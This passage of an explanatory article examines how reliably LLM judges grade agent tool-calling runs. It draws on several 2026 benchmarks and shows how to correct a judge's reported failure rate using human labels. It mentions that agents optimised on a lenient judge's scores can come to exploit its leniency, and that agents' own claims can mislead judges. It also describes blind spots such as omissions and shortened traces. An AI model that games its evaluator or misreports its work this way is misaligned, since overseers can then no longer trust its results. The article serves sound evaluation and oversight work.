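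The rubric had the largest effect, but it also contained many of the code's scoring rules, such as ignoring argument values. A judge given those rules will naturally agree more with the code, so the test doesn't show that a rubric helps a judge notice errors it would otherwise miss.

A jury helps when its members make different mistakes, because the majority can then correct each one. These six judges mostly made the same mistakes. When grading without the expected calls, two judges gave the same mark 92.6% of the time on average, mainly because all six gave so many full marks. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

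The study's advice to use GPT-OSS-20B for graders that only pass or fail a run is unsafe. The model's alignment rises from 84.0% to 97.0% when Verma and colleagues convert its marks to two levels. But the conversion turns every 0.5 into whichever verdict agrees with the code, so a judge that answered 0.5 every time would reach 100%.

### People's verdicts on the code's scores

All these results treat the code's scores as correct. To check those scores, Verma and colleagues gave 120 hard records to human annotators, one annotator per record. The annotators agreed with 445 of the 480 scores (92.7%). They disagreed most about parameters, usually because the code had deducted marks for an extra argument that the schema allows.

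The figure is probably too high because the annotators saw the code's score before deciding whether they agreed with it. Seeing the score could have anchored their judgments, which is the same effect the study tests for in LLM judges. Each record also had only one annotator, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

Verma and colleagues then corrected the 35 disputed scores and measured the judges' alignment again. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest alignment at 79.4%, and QwQ-32B fell from 82.9% to 74.3%. These numbers need checking before anyone uses them to choose a judge, because changing 35 of 480 scores can lower a judge's alignment by at most 7.3 points, but four of the six published drops are larger, up to 10.2 points for Gemini.

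### Finding the faulty step in a real run

AgentJudgeBench leaves out much of what makes grading hard. It has no tool outputs and doesn't grade argument values, so it can't test whether a judge would detect the lampshade.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used real runs from five models attempting 200 tasks, including research questions and customer service. For each run, two people independently labelled every step as correct, neutral or wrong, and they agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps. If a step was wrong, later steps that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake.

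Gemini 3 Flash (preview) with reasoning did best of the 20 judges tested. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, and in 65.8% of runs it either identified the first error or correctly found no errors. The second figure matters more to someone repairing an agent, because the first error is the one to fix.

According to the benchmark's statistics, roughly 63% of all steps were correct, so that is the full-marks baseline, the score a judge would get by approving everything. The best judge scored well above it. On the part taken from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a collection of tool-calling tasks, the baseline was about 77%, and most of the 20 judges scored below it.

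The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined closely both labeled too many steps "correct", especially neutral ones, such as a reasonable search that finds nothing. The value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later in the run.

Reasoning helped more than in AgentJudgeBench, probably because a judge of a real run has to compare each step with what earlier tools returned, while a judge in AgentJudgeBench mainly has to check names and order. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on first errors from 55.0% to 65.8%, and Qwen3-8B's from 40.7% to 46.0%. But reasoning doesn't always help, since GPT-5.2's reasoning version labelled 71.0% of steps correctly, compared with 74.8% for its chat version.

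The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have influenced them. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. That is somewhat below 89.1%, so the suggestions may have had a small effect. However, the final labels differed from each model's suggestions on more than a quarter of the steps.

### Telling a right call from a plausible wrong one

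Choosing between two calls might be easier for a judge than grading one on its own. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 984 pairs. The judge reads the run so far and chooses between a correct next call and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best general-purpose model, averaging 75.1%. It chose correctly in 93.0% of the pairs from one source but only 45.9% of those from the Berkeley leaderboard, where GPT-5 scored 44.1%. In one of these pairs, a user wants some files copied into a backup folder. The copying tool works only on files in the current folder, so the right call changes the folder first. The wrong call tries to copy the files immediately. That seems closer to what the user asked for, so a judge that hasn't read the tool's description closely will choose it. A call that skips a policy check could mislead a judge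 in the same way.

Scores below 50% can also be a sign of bad labels. Li and colleagues had three models, including the two just named, verify the pairs, and people agreed with 96 of 100 verified labels. It is strange that models that helped approve the labels then chose against them so often. The verification asked whether one particular call was better than the other, which may have encouraged the models to agree. Alternatively, the leaderboard's pairs may include many of the disputed cases that went to people.

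Planting a known error in a run removes most of the doubt about whether its label is right. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, took runs by research agents and had a language model insert one error into each. People then checked that the error was there and that the original didn't contain it. The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds if it scores the original higher.

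On errors in tool use, the best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded in 54.5% of cases. A tie counts as a failure, and a judge will often give a long run the same score with and without one small error, so this rate shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Still, when the judge fails, its score wouldn't alert anyone to the error. Results also varied by type of error, with GPT-5.4 detecting 10 of 11 structural errors in tool use but only 20 of 54 "groundedness" errors, where the run's evidence doesn't support what the agent did. The lampshade refund, a well-formed call for the wrong item, resembles a groundedness error.

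Judging single steps worked better than judging whole runs. When given a rubric for both, GPT-5.4 had a success rate on planted reasoning errors of 37.1% on whole runs and 55.7% on single steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. Like the comparisons based on human-marked traces, these results support dividing the work. They may overstate the gain, however, if the judge saw only the edited step and so didn't have to find it. On single steps, adding a rubric hardly changed these two judges' results and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 34.3% to 21.4%.

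### Judging shortened traces

In practice, a judge often sees less than the full trace. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took runs that judges had graded correctly from full traces and had the same judges grade them again from shortened versions. The right answers stayed the same. They tested seven judge models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash from August 2026, on four benchmarks.

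| What the judge no longer saw | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| The separate calls inside a merged action | 31.0% |
| Work that the agent had delegated to another agent | 30.9% |
| Earlier steps, replaced by a marker | 20.3% |

When calls were merged, judges lost some of their correct verdicts, giving either a wrong verdict or none, and their instructions affected which was more common. Judges that gave their verdict directly lost 16.4% of their correct verdicts, nearly always by giving a wrong one instead. Judges that first had to state whether the evidence was sufficient lost 34.5%, but in more than two thirds of those cases they gave no verdict. The second kind of judge is safer to use, even though it loses more correct verdicts, because a person can review a missing verdict, while a wrong one goes unnoticed. This is a good reason to let a judge answer "unclear".

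Restoring the hidden parts recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Some of that recovery is chance, because in a smaller test, asking the judge again with the same shortened trace recovered 22.5% to 33.1%. In that test, restoring only the names and order of the hidden calls recovered 34.0% to 53.9%, and restoring everything recovered 73.6% to 82.5%. A summary of which tools ran is therefore a poor substitute for their arguments and returns.

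The experiment counts only verdicts that were right at first. Some wrong verdicts may have become right on the shortened trace, so overall accuracy probably fell by less than these percentages.

### Checking a judge on a labelled sample

Any text in a trace, including tool outputs and the agent's own claims, can mislead a judge. No prompt in these studies made judges reliable enough to use unchecked, so anyone running an evaluation has to measure how often their judge is wrong.

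The first safeguard is to leave to code whatever code can settle, so that the judge has fewer decisions to get wrong.

For the rest, people should label a sample of runs and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed, because reviewing only flagged runs reveals false alarms but no missed errors. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict first, and two people should label at least some of the runs. If two careful people disagree on one step in ten, as in AgentProcessBench, a judge that disagrees with one of them as often may be doing as well as a person.

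Comparing the judge's grades with human grades should produce two numbers, the share of bad runs that the judge fails and the share of good runs that it passes. Overall agreement doesn't separate the two. If 80% of an agent's runs are good, a judge that passes every run agrees with people 80% of the time without identifying any of the bad runs.

Passing a bad run is usually worse than failing a good one. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that this type of error, more than overall agreement, decides whether a judge is safe to use. If a judge accepts an agent's account of its own work, it passes broken agents, and developers miss it when a new version is worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds that leniency is a consistent error. It therefore doesn't cancel out over many runs as random errors tend to, and agents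 trained or selected by the judge's scores can come to exploit it.

### Correcting the reported rate

Once the two shares are known, they can be used to correct the judge's results. Suppose a judge flags 20% of the shop agent's runs as bad. On labelled runs, it caught 70% of the bad ones and cleared 95% of the good ones. If `b` is the true share of bad runs, the flags consist of 70% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones:

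```text
0.20 = 0.70 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)
b    = (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05)
     = 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 0.23
```

So about 23% of the runs are bad, or 231 out of 1,000. The judge flags 162 of these and misses the other 69, and it also wrongly flags 38 good runs. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The 23% is less certain than it looks, because the 70% and the 95% are themselves estimates. Suppose they come from 200 human-labelled runs, where the judge caught 28 of 40 bad runs and cleared 152 of 160 good ones, and that the judge has graded 1,000 other runs. The usual approximation then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 31%. Having the judge grade more runs would barely narrow the interval. Even with unlimited grades, the estimate would be uncertain by more than six points either way,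 and only more human labels would reduce that.

If the 200 labelled runs are a random sample of the 1,000 that the judge graded, there is a better method. In the sample, 28 of the 36 flagged runs were bad, as were 12 of the 164 that the judge passed. Applying these shares to all 1,000 runs gives

`0.20 × 28/36 + 0.80 × 12/164 ≈ 0.21`

with an interval from about 17% to 26%. That is narrower than the first interval, and also narrower than the one from the 200 human labels alone, which runs from about 14% to 26%. The first method is for cases where the labels come from elsewhere, such as an earlier version of the agent.

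Reusing old labels has a risk, however. It assumes that the judge catches the same share of errors in the new version, and that can fail if the agent starts to make different mistakes. Suppose the judge catches 90% of runs with a wrong call but only 40% of runs with an omission, and two versions of the agent each have 200 bad runs in 1,000:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad because of a wrong call | 120 | 40 |
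| Bad because of an omission | 80 | 160 |
| Bad runs caught | 108 + 32 = 140 | 36 + 64 = 100 |
| Good runs flagged (5%) | 40 | 40 |
| Share of runs flagged | 18% | 14% |
| Corrected with version 1's rates | 20% | 14% |

The second version is as bad as the first, but it appears six points better because the judge misses more of its errors. An update that makes an agent stop early could produce this result, since judges overlook omissions more easily than wrong calls.

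Evaluators can address this by measuring how accurately the judge detects correctness errors and coverage gaps separately, then using each measurement to correct the corresponding reported rate. This needs enough labelled examples of both kinds. If omissions are rare in the sample, the evaluator can delete a required call from some good runs and measure how often the judge detects the omission, as *Time to REFLECT* did with other errors. Planted omissions may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, so they can't fully replace human labels.

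The correction doesn't make a very weak judge's results reliable. If a judge catches 30% of bad runs and flags 10% of good ones, the correction divides by only 0.20, so an error of one point in the share of flagged runs becomes five points in the result. If the share of flagged runs is below the judge's false-alarm rate, the corrected share is negative. The correction also applies only to totals. It can estimate that 69 bad runs got through, but not which ones, so a refund that must not go wrong still needs its own check before the money is sent.
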